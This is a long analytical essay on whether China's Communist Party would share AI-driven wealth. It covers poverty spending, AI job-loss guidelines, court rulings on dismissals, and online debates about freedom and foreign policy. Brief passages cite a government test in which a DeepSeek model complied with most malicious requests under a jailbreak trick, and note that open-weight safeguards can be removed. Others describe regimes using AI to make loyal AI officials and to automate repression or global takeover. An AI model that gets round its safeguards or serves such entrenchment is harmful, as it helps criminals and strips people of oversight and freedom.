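Anti-poverty funds totaled nearly 1.6 trillion yuan from 2013 to 2020, or about 16,000 yuan for each of the roughly 100 million people whom officials counted as poor at the start. In 2020 the funds came to about 355 billion yuan, more than the 311 billion that the residents' pension scheme paid to 160 million people in 2019. Including loans and other assistance, the government puts the 2020 total at up to 1 percent of GDP.

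### What the campaign achieved

By the end, almost no one was below the official poverty line. Families also gained much that income figures don't measure, such as better roads and safer houses.

It is much less clear how much the spending itself reduced poverty. The World Bank says the data for a robust evaluation of costs and benefits aren't available, partly because so much of the money went outside the government budget. Freije-Rodriguez and Zhao compared provinces from 2010 to 2017 and found that 10 percent more anti-poverty money per poor person lowered the poverty rate by only 0.16 to 0.77 percent. Lugo and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant, but the World Bank says it was not, perhaps because the sample was small. The study left out subsidized loans and some other programs, and it ended three years before the campaign did.

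The results at the end of 2020 also don't show how long the gains would last. The leadership decided to maintain support for another five years so that families wouldn't fall back into poverty. This was sensible and shows that the leaders did not lose interest after declaring victory. But a family that needs continuing support to stay above a low poverty line is less secure than one whose daughter has found a steady job in the city.

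### Why the Party bothered

The need for labor explains part of the campaign. Officials called their approach "development-oriented" and tried above all to give poor households a way to earn a living. They trained people, lent them money, found them factory jobs and sold their produce online. But a government interested only in output would hardly have sent millions of officials into the mountains when it could have spent the money on richer places.

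Xi's deadline better explains why officials worked so hard. He had made ending extreme poverty by 2020 one of his top priorities, and officials who failed could damage their careers. But the deadline doesn't explain why he chose that goal. He may have cared about poor people. He may also have wanted the prestige of ending extreme poverty, which would strengthen the Party's legitimacy among people who had never been to a poor village.

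The treatment of old villagers makes the second explanation more plausible. Many lived in the same places, and raising their pensions would have needed no work teams and little paperwork. But a leader can never declare a pension increase complete, and it commits his successors to keep paying. A leadership that cared mainly about poor people's welfare would probably have raised pensions as well as running the campaign. The campaign still counts in the optimist's favor, though a leader who wanted only the credit might have run a similar one.

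After transformative AI, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might still want credit and admiration, and might therefore make sure that nobody went hungry. But he would be more likely to choose goals he could announce and complete than to give people an income they could rely on for life.

### A poorer state and people who might work again

China was much poorer when many of these decisions were made. Output per person in 1998 was less than a quarter of its 2018 level, and local governments were trying to pay for layoffs on a scale they had never faced. Even a caring government might have offered allowances just as small. Poverty is a weaker excuse for the low rural pension in 2026, when doubling the pension would cost about 0.4 percent of output.

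The government could also expect future work from many of the people it helped. Most laid-off state workers were young enough to find other jobs, and poor villagers could take factory jobs. Nearly all school-age children in registered poor households were attending school by the end of the campaign, and many would work for decades. Even a grandmother who had stopped farming could look after a child while the parents worked in Guangdong. So the Party's help for these groups doesn't show what it would do for people whose work it never expected to need again.

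The closest match to this group is the people supported by tekun, a program for those who cannot work, have no income and have nobody to care for them. In 2019 it supported 4.7 million people with an average of 727 yuan a month, far more than rural dibao or the farmers' pension paid. Neither a need for labor nor a fear of unrest can easily explain this, so it is evidence of concern for welfare. But the program cost only 0.04 percent of GDP, and it excludes anyone with a relative who provides care.

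## The Party's response to jobs lost to AI

AI is already taking over some people's work in China, so the Party has had to start deciding what to do for them. Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs lost, but the losses haven't yet raised overall unemployment. The urban rate averaged 5.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

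### The push to adopt AI

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus," includes targets for how widely people and firms should be using AI agents and smart devices: above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The government promised more public money, loans and state purchasing to help. By the end of 2025 more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*

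AI Plus has one short passage on employment. Under it, officials should use AI to create new jobs and improve old ones, promote AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, support training, and steer innovation toward industries likely to hire. The policy's general aims include sharing the benefits of AI with everyone, but the employment passage offers no income to people who lose their jobs.

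In March 2026 the labor minister, Wang Xiaoping, was optimistic about new jobs. Her ministry had recognized 72 new occupations in five years, more than 20 directly related to AI, and expected each to employ 300,000 to 500,000 people in its early stages, according to People's Daily Online's *China to harness AI in creating new jobs* (2026). Twenty such occupations would employ 6 to 10 million people, but some of those people may already have been doing similar work under another title, so the net gain could be much smaller. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, judged at the time that adopting AI seemed a higher priority than dealing with job losses in advance, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*.

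More detailed plans followed the new five-year plan for 2026–2030. The State Council's *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), an employment plan released in June, requires officials, at a minimum, to avoid the risk of large-scale unemployment, and links employment to the country's long-term stability. A labor and social security plan from July aims to find new work for 25 million unemployed city workers by 2030 and help another 6.5 million people who have particular difficulty getting hired. The labor ministry also plans 50 million places on subsidized training courses.

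### The October guidelines

The most specific policy on AI and jobs came on October 23, 2026, when the State Council's General Office (2026) published *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见*, a set of guidelines on making AI compatible with employment. They contain 18 tasks, and several of them would slow automation down or soften its effects:

- Officials should be cautious about how far and how fast AI spreads in industries that employ many people.
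- When a project needs the government's permission to enter a market and could cost many jobs, reviewers should assess the risk to employment before approving it.
- Companies introducing AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period," in which they warn the affected workers early and help them move to other jobs.
- Local governments should offer displaced workers career advice, training and help with starting a business, and pay unemployment benefits in full and on time to those who are insured.

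Most of these measures leave a lot of discretion to companies and local officials. Suppose a bank wants to replace 2,000 call-center workers with AI. The General Office encourages the bank to try out a buffer period, but doesn't specify how much warning workers should get or penalize a bank that gives none. If the project gets an employment review and the result is bad, officials have to help the workers find other jobs, but they don't have to stop the project.

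One task, on improving income distribution for the age of AI, is mostly about pay at work. Under it, companies should design suitable salaries for AI staff, reward highly skilled people well, and use official reference points for skilled workers' minimum pay. They should also invest in AI tools that help workers make their labor more valuable. None of these measures would help people whom no employer would hire at any wage.

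Elsewhere in the guidelines, the General Office tells officials to use the gains from AI to protect jobs and improve people's lives, and calls for research on how AI will affect the distribution of income. A future government could base cash payments on the instruction about gains, but that instruction has no budget for now.

### Court rulings against dismissals

Two disputes over dismissals got more attention abroad than most of these plans. The law is narrower than the ban on replacing workers with AI that many headlines suggested China had imposed.

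Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) describes both disputes. In Hangzhou, an employee named Zhou checked the quality of AI-generated sentences for a technology company. The company decided that AI had reduced the need for this work and offered Zhou another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract. Zhou won compensation in arbitration. The company sued in a district court and lost, then lost its appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. The appeal court published the case in April 2026 as one of several model cases on AI and workers' rights.

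An employee named Liu had entered map data by hand for a Beijing firm since 2009. The firm switched to collecting the data with AI in early 2024, closed Liu's division and dismissed Liu late that year. Liu won compensation in arbitration, and the city's labor bureau publicized the result in December 2025.

Both cases depended on a clause in China's Labor Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. Beijing's guidelines reserve this for events that the employer could neither foresee nor control, such as a natural disaster. The Hangzhou court held that adopting AI is a company's own business decision, so the company can't use it as grounds for dismissal. According to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can’t lay off workers because of AI*, the court also found that the company hadn't proved it was impossible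 to keep Zhou, and that the job it offered instead was unreasonable.

The rulings came from city courts and don't bind other Chinese courts, although judges often pay attention to cases that the authorities publicize. The Labor Contract Law allows mass layoffs after a "major technological innovation," provided the company first tries to change the workers' contracts, consults them or their union, and reports its plan to the labor authorities. A company that dismissed 200 people in this way might therefore have a stronger legal case than the company that dismissed Zhou.

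The remedy in both cases was money. Chinese law normally sets compensation for unlawful dismissal at two months' pay for each year of service, twice the ordinary severance. A worker who earned 25,000 yuan a month for five years would get 250,000 yuan. If AI did the same work for almost nothing, the company would recover that sum from ten months of saved wages.

Still, the rulings give workers some bargaining power. A company that faces a lawsuit has a reason to offer retraining or a decent alternative job, as the Hangzhou court recommended. But the rulings help only people who already have an employment contract. A graduate who was never hired because AI does entry-level work has no employer to sue. The rulings also cost the government nothing, since employers pay.

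### Who is out of work and who is insured

Young people have by far the most trouble finding work. In October 2026, 17.2 percent of the urban labor force aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was unemployed, according to 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The rate was 7.3 percent for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent for those aged 30 to 59. Two months earlier, the youth rate had reached a record, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026), although the statistics bureau has published figures on this basis only since January 2024.

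AI may be part of the reason, but these figures can't show how large a part. A record 12.7 million graduates were due to enter the labor market in 2026, just as the government lowered its growth target to between 4.5 and 5 percent, according to The Straits Times' *As employment pressures grow, China turns to AI to create new jobs* (2026). Unemployment figures also miss people with very little work, such as a graduate who delivers a few meals a week, because China, like most countries, counts anyone who did one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed.

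Unemployment insurance is China's main program that pays people because they have lost a job. It covered 251 million people at the end of September 2026, according to 黃 in *《駐京專電》人社部：力爭「十五五」時期基本養老保險參保率穩定在95%以上*. China has well over 700 million workers, so about a third have this insurance. Many of the others are farmers or work for themselves. The human resources ministry's target for 2026–2030 is 255 million, only 4 million more.

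To claim unemployment insurance, a person must normally have paid into the fund for at least a year and lost the job involuntarily, and benefits last no more than two years. Most new graduates therefore can't claim, although their age group has the highest unemployment. *站在2025回頭望*, an account of Chinese unemployment from the independent outlet Mangmang, quotes an online commenter who had been out of work for nearly a year without being able to claim, and who wondered whether the official statistics included such people.

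China's unemployment insurance fund paid 161.6 billion yuan in living benefits and health insurance for unemployed people in 2025, 34.2 percent more than the year before, and ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026). Its total spending in the first five months of 2026 was the highest for those months since records began in 2013, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸人社部最新數據出爐 1至5月失業保險支出創新高* (2026). The rise probably reflects more people claiming benefits they were already entitled to, so it is weak evidence that the benefits have become more generous. The 2025 payments were still little more than 0.1 percent of China's output.

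Platform workers, such as drivers and couriers who get work through apps, are less protected. Many have no employment contract, so the Hangzhou ruling doesn't help them. Officials are expanding a pilot program that insures them against injuries at work, and want platforms and workers to share pension contributions. The labor ministry is also preparing rules on platform workers' rights, according to 世界新聞網's *前八月城鎮失業率5.2% 中國人社部：將使用AI促進就業*.

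However, the ministry's named priorities for unemployment insurance were small companies, self-employed people with employees, and social organizations. A taxi driver who lost his passengers to driverless cars might by then have a pension and accident insurance, but nothing to replace his earnings. He would probably not qualify for dibao, which excludes most people who can work.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

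Some Chinese economists want the government to go much further. The best known is Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a leading specialist on China's labor market. In his July 2024 essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai expects AI to destroy jobs faster than it creates them and calls for a "Chinese-style welfare state." He wants benefits to be universal because officials will find it increasingly hard to tell whether someone has lost work to AI or chosen to "lie flat."

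Cai also suggests that society could change what it counts as a job. A would-be writer who has never sold anything counts as unemployed today, but a rich enough society could call writing employment and pay the writer with a public transfer. Like the public welfare posts, this would let the state support people despite the leadership's dislike of "welfarism." Cai also mentions a universal basic income, without quite recommending it.

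Cai returned to the subject in October 2026. Zhu Yanran's *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (2026), a Yicai business news report on the debate around the new guidelines, quotes him as saying that this may be a brief quiet period before AI has larger effects, and that the government should use the time to prepare. In the same report, Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University supports giving displaced workers a stable income during the transition, partly to avoid sharp social conflict. Wei Qijia, who works at a research center under the state planning agency, wants to restrain automation that replaces workers without benefiting society.

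Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, propose planned cuts in legal working hours. They start from a standard model in which automation moves some tasks from people to machines, but new tasks also appear for people to do. When they add machines that can teach themselves, the model predicts more severe effects on employment and possibly a wider gap between high and low incomes. They argue that a shorter working week would spread the remaining work efficiently and fairly.

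Shorter hours would be hard to enforce. China's standard working week is already 40 hours, but employees at Chinese companies worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in October 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Китае уровень безработицы в январе-октябре составил 5,2%* (2026). Spreading the same total hours over 40-hour weeks would take about 21 percent more workers, though each would earn less unless hourly pay rose. Shorter hours would also do little once AI did nearly all the work, because they only share out the work that remains.

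The state could instead collect some of the income that AI produces, by taxing automation or owning the AI. Taxing automation would run counter to current policy, because the government is increasing its financial support for AI. Government funds already invest in AI companies, and the returns could one day help pay for Yang's proposed income for every citizen. Under the October guidelines, however, the funds' purpose is to help AI companies grow and create jobs.

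| Proposal | Supporter | Official position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and help finding a new job | Most participants in the debate | Adopted, with targets for 2030 |
| Restraining some automation | Wei | In the October guidelines, without fixed limits |
| Better pensions and injury insurance for platform workers | The labor ministry | Adopted, and expanding |
| Universal benefits | Cai | Not in the October guidelines |
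| Shorter legal working hours | Bai and colleagues | Not in the October guidelines, which repeat existing rights to rest and leave |
| An income for every citizen from state-owned AI | Yang | Not in the October guidelines |

The government has so far adopted the proposals that keep people in work or insure those who have jobs. It might still adopt others. Cai, a prominent scholar, can call publicly for a welfare state, so the idea is evidently not taboo.

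### Protecting jobs and paying people without them

A government can respond to automation by protecting jobs or by guaranteeing people an income whether or not they have a job. Nearly all the Chinese measures protect jobs. Unemployment insurance pays people who aren't working, but only for a limited time and only if they or their employers have paid into it.

Any of the three motives for sharing would lead the Party to protect jobs while most people still work. Leaders who cared about welfare would want to spare people the hardship and humiliation of losing a job. Leaders who needed consent would worry about millions of unemployed people in the cities, as they did during the layoffs of the late 1990s. Leaders who needed labor would want a dismissed bookkeeper to retrain as a nurse, because China's workforce is aging. So we can infer little from the October guidelines about which motive the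 Party has.

A lasting income for people without jobs would be much better evidence for the optimistic argument, especially if it also reached people who posed no threat and were unlikely to work again. The childcare subsidy already goes to parents without jobs, but it is meant to encourage people to have children, who would be future workers.

Some of the Party's actions suggest real concern for workers. Courts ruled against employers in an industry that the leadership badly wants to grow. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that legal scholars welcomed the Hangzhou decision as a reassuring signal. Directing AI first toward dangerous and hard-to-fill jobs would help workers even if protests were unlikely. If officials do slow automation in industries with many workers, they will give up some output.

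The same policies can also look like an attempt to prevent unrest while the state pays companies to automate. The State Council set deadlines and percentage targets for adopting AI in August 2025. But it published its guidelines on protecting workers 14 months later, and they mostly use words like "encourage" and "explore." The guidelines add job losses from AI to the risks covered by the government's existing system for preventing mass unemployment, and call for better monitoring and early warning. AI Plus also promotes using AI in policing and in early warning of threats to public security.

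The combination of firm targets for adoption and loose protections for workers fits the second reading better, because a leadership worried mainly about workers would probably have made more of the protections compulsory. The leadership may still be concerned about them. Governments in many countries subsidize new technology and rely on training to help the people it displaces, often believing this will work.

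Chinese officials also seem to be preparing for milder effects than transformative AI would have. They expect an aging China to run short of workers, and AI to create new occupations as well as destroy old ones. Under those conditions, retraining makes sense, and a permanent income for everyone would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. Their failure to plan such an income is therefore only weak evidence that they would refuse to provide one if most work disappeared.

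Better evidence may come fairly soon. An insured worker who lost a job to AI in late 2026 and never found another would run out of unemployment benefits by the end of 2028. If many people were in this position, the government would have to decide whether to extend their benefits, create jobs for them, or leave them to rely on savings and family.

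## What material sharing leaves out

If the Party paid every Chinese citizen a comfortable income for as long as it governed, as the optimist expects, that would provide material sharing and much of the security that benign use requires. But citizens might still be unable to speak or organize freely, and the payments would not cover the nearly seven billion people who are not Chinese citizens.

### Welfare and freedom as goals

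A person's welfare is how well her life goes for her, and her freedom is what other people let her do. A retired teacher in Chengdu might have a generous pension, a warm flat and an excellent AI doctor, while censors ban her memoir because one chapter is about June 1989. If freedom matters only for its effect on welfare, her loss is the frustration she feels, which may be small. If freedom matters in itself, the ban wrongs her even if she soon stops minding.

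People can report fairly good lives without political freedom. A commenter on OscarD's essay looked up how people rate their own lives in the World Happiness Report. China scored 5.9, just below South Korea's 6.0, although South Koreans are much richer and elect their government. Taiwan scored 6.7. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their discontent, as they do in polls about Xi, so the true gaps could be wider.

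Freedom also helps people keep what they have. The journalist and the legislators could campaign for higher rural pensions because the censors let them. If AI removed every complaint before anyone else read it, the Party could cut citizens' income and nobody would learn how many others were angry.

### A comfortable future with little moral change

OscarD judges futures mostly by the welfare in them, including that of the trillions of people and digital minds (AI systems that could feel) that might exist if civilization spread into space. OscarD calls the persecution of minorities today deeply tragic but expects it to make little difference to total welfare, because nearly everyone in a Party-led future would be culturally Han Chinese. One reason so few minorities would remain is that the Party might have assimilated them by force. This way of counting is uncomfortable, because forced assimilation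 would itself reduce the weight given to minorities. The gains of the reform era already had similar limits, since the Party was detaining Uyghurs en masse in Xinjiang while it celebrated the end of rural poverty.

OscarD also expects AI to make central planning work better and to prevent blunders on the scale of the Great Leap Forward. It might, but the Great Leap famine grew worse partly because local officials exaggerated their harvests when telling the truth was dangerous. Faster computers do not help a planner whose staff are afraid to report bad news, though satellites and sensors could make lying harder.

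So average welfare might be fairly high. OscarD nevertheless thinks such a future would lose most of its possible value, for these reasons:

1. The best futures probably differ a great deal from anything people now imagine, so reaching them requires people to keep changing their moral views. Over recent centuries, for example, many societies came to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously.
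2. Liberal societies are better at producing such changes, because people can argue for strange ideas and try them out.
3. Under the Party, one leader or a few would hold nearly all the power, and they would probably not allow that kind of argument.

How much this matters depends on how much better the best possible future would be than a comfortable one. If the best future scores 100 and comfortable stagnation under the Party scores 90, humanity would lose a tenth of the possible value. If comfortable stagnation scores 1, humanity would lose 99 percent of it, and whether the Party shared its wealth would hardly affect the total. OscarD thinks the difference could be astronomical, but someone who believes that health, companionship and plenty are most of what makes life good will disagree.

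Another commenter, titotal, objects that the essay treats the Party's present values as permanent, although the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century. OscarD replies that the leaders could use AI to make their values permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how that might work. AI could use vast amounts of data to identify dissenters, and a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones. If one state also came to govern the world, no rival would be left to push it to change.

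This answers the historical point well, because the largest change in the Party's outlook came after Mao died and his colleagues abandoned much of what he had wanted. AI officials built to stay loyal to a dead leader's program would not abandon it.

The claim that the West is better at moral change has less support. When a commenter asked about China's own philosophical traditions, OscarD admitted that the judgment was based on "vibes." Joseph_Chu points to Mohism, a Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences for everyone, more than two thousand years before Europeans developed utilitarianism. Another commenter suggests that a pragmatic China might replace farmed animals with alternative proteins sooner than the United States, where the subject could become partisan. OscarD's better evidence is Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's heritage but is far more liberal and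 pluralistic. If that comparison is sound, the Party's system of government is the obstacle to moral change, rather than Chinese culture.

### Wei Dai's reply

In a reply to OscarD, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, doubts that a Western lead would preserve what OscarD values. He argues that Western government may not last once AI has transformed the economy, wherever the transformation starts. He expects the most efficient AI economy to run on copies of one central system, or on systems that share its values, which would leave little of today's pluralism. He also fears that Western subcultures could break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules, even cruel ones. He adds that some ideas OscarD would presumably hate most, such as eternal punishment for sinners, are more prominent in the West. Dai is torn and says he may slightly prefer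 a future dominated by the Party, despite his family's past with it, though he considers both futures incredibly risky.

David Althaus, who studies such attitudes, offered survey evidence against Dai's assumption about punishment. He and his colleagues asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that made deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. A colleague of Althaus's replied that someone answering at random would be very unlikely to count as a consistent endorser. The survey is only weak evidence against Dai's assumption, because the gap is a few percentage points and the researchers kept only 1,084 of 2,980 respondents after quality checks.

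OscarD responds to worries about American democracy by arguing that a country that might become autocratic is still better than one that already is. This is true if the worst outcome on each side is an ordinary autocracy. Dai worries about something worse, and another commenter likewise expects an American-led future to have a wider range of outcomes, with a higher chance of the very worst. Whether to prefer the United States then depends partly on how much risk of a horrifying future a person would accept for a better chance of an excellent one.

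### People outside China

The fall in Chinese poverty says little about how the Party would treat foreigners. Its dealings with poorer countries are more relevant.

China's state banks have lent developing countries more than a trillion dollars since 2000, much of it since 2013 under the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's program of building infrastructure abroad. The Export-Import Bank of China lent Ethiopia much of the money for a railway to the port of Djibouti, and Chinese state firms built it. Ethiopia got a railway it could not have paid for on its own and a large debt. When Zambia could not repay its foreign debts, China and other government lenders agreed in 2023 to charge less interest and wait longer for repayment, but did not write off the sum Zambia had borrowed.

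A self-interested government would have made these loans too. They gave work to Chinese builders who had run short of it at home, and helped China get minerals and votes at the United Nations. In an automated economy, the Party would no longer need jobs for Chinese builders, but it would still want copper and cobalt, perhaps more than ever. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has both, would have much more to bargain with than The Gambia.

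Gifts to countries with nothing to offer in return would be better evidence of concern for foreigners, and China gives few. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* puts Chinese foreign aid at 0.07 percent of GDP and American aid at 1.2 percent. The American figure is too high and may be a share of the federal budget instead of GDP, so the true gap is smaller. China is also poorer than the United States, and rich countries usually give more.

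Chinese companies have released many of their AI models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run them. This benefit is unusually secure, because a hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own computers whatever Beijing later decides. But criminals can also download the models and remove their safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

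Giving models away makes commercial sense for companies that are behind, because it wins them users and pushes down the leaders' prices. A company with the best model has much less reason to do it. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories already seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. The releases are therefore poor evidence about what the Party would share with foreigners if it were ahead.

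The Party might also want to spread its values through these models, but so far they are poorly suited to that. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared how models and people answered two standard questionnaires on moral values, and found that Chinese models tended to reinforce American values. This is probably because their training texts are mostly in English and their training methods were designed in the United States. Censorship is a separate matter, since a model can give American answers about family life and still refuse to discuss the 1989 protests.

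Beijing has also promised to help poorer countries use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, and a year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The resolution is not binding and does not commit China to spending any particular amount. Training foreign officials on Chinese systems would help their countries and also win customers for Chinese firms. A promise to give every country a fixed share of AI income would be much harder to explain by self-interest, but the resolution contains no such promise.

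Some exports help foreign governments at their citizens' expense. According to Anthropic, Chinese surveillance technology has enabled autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent more effectively.

Foreigners might reasonably settle for being left alone. Panickssery argues that China would leave them alone, because it has one foreign military base, compared with more than 700 American ones, has one mutual-defense treaty, and has little history of overthrowing distant governments or spreading its system abroad. China's wars since 1949 have mostly been with neighbors, including India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. But the Party claims Taiwan, whose 23 million people govern themselves, and has never ruled out taking it by force.

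Panickssery raises the main objection himself. A European in 1895 could have dismissed American industry because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent, but that judgment would soon have proved badly wrong. China may have been restrained because it had too much to lose from conquest. A commenter on the essay thinks that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so. This objection has the same form as the labor-dependence thesis, in that the Party behaved well toward distant countries under conditions that transformative AI could remove.

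### The comparison with the United States

Defenders of the Party often answer such doubts by asking who else could be trusted with the technology. An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 proposes judging how a country would share future abundance by how it shares its wealth now. The essay concludes that the United States falls short, but does not apply the same standard to China. Four measures are available for both countries.

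| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and social insurance contributions, share of GDP | 23% (2024) | 25.2% (2023) |
| Public social spending, share of GDP | About the same as Mexico and Turkey | Just below the OECD average |
| Health costs that families pay themselves | At least 27% | 11% |
| Household consumption, share of GDP | 38.8% (2020) | 68% (2020) |

The health figures come from Duesterberg and Aibel, who write for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing. The comparison of social spending combines two sources. *Does a weak social safety net hold back private consumption in China?* reports that China's social spending as a share of GDP has more than doubled since 2010 and is now about the same as Mexico's and Turkey's. In an OECD chart for 2024, those two countries rank last among the members, and the United States is near the middle.

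On these measures the American state does more for its citizens than the Chinese state does. But neither government is unusually generous for its country's income, and much of the difference reflects America's greater wealth, because richer countries usually spend a larger share of their income on welfare.

The case against the United States is stronger on what the country's extra wealth has done for poor Americans. Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality* shows that incomes at the top are considerably higher in the United States than in Germany, but incomes at the bottom are not. A country can therefore become very rich without its poorest people living better than the poor in a less rich country. This warning about abundance applies to China too.

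Even a terrible outcome in the United States would not be evidence that the Party would share. Suppose someone puts the chance of wide sharing at 50 percent under the Party and 60 percent under the American government, then learns something that lowers the American figure to 30 percent. The Party now ranks first, but its chance is still 50 percent. The new information might even lower that chance, if it showed that rich and powerful people everywhere resist redistribution. The ranking matters to someone choosing between the two countries, but a farmer in Gansu cannot use it to learn whether her payments will continue.

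A deeper problem with the standard is that both governments now share wealth with people whose work they need. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes a version of the labor-dependence argument about countries in general and predicts less redistribution in future, though existing democracies might resist this for a while. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a commenter is more hopeful about the United States because its voters can change direction every few years. If AI ruined most people's economic position, Americans could elect a government that paid everyone an income, which the Chinese could not do. OscarD thinks the Party would probably still support people who were no longer useful, but would be more surprised if the United States let its people fall into great deprivation than if China did.

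That advantage lasts only while voters control the people who control the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. An American president who no longer needed voters, soldiers or Congress would have no more reason to share than the Party's general secretary.

### Repression as the decisive objection

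Some people consider a Party victory far worse than an American one, whatever happened to incomes. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, fears that AI will replace the people who carry out repression. The Party runs the authoritarian government best placed to use AI this way, because China has skilled AI laboratories and an enormous security apparatus. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the police combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It also expects the countries that lead in AI to set the rules for how others use it.

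Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from the tighter limits on chip exports that it recommends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies promoted the Chinese threat in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used that threat in an essay against AI safety regulation. These commercial interests are a reason to check the argument, but the Chinese general's refusal in 1989 supports its central point.

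The optimists could be right about wealth and Anthropic could still be right about repression, because a government could pay all its citizens well and imprison anyone who criticized it. So they partly disagree about what matters. The commenter who valued fair distribution a hundred times as much as American-style free speech was probably imagining today's censorship, which people can evade and future leaders can relax. Permanent automated control would be much worse, because it would also prevent people from correcting any other mistake, including a decision to stop sharing wealth.

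Someone can believe all this without supporting a race against China. One commenter on OscarD's essay suggests that the Chinese government might be worse for welfare than most liberal democracies, but that raising international tensions to stop it from winning might still do far more harm than good.
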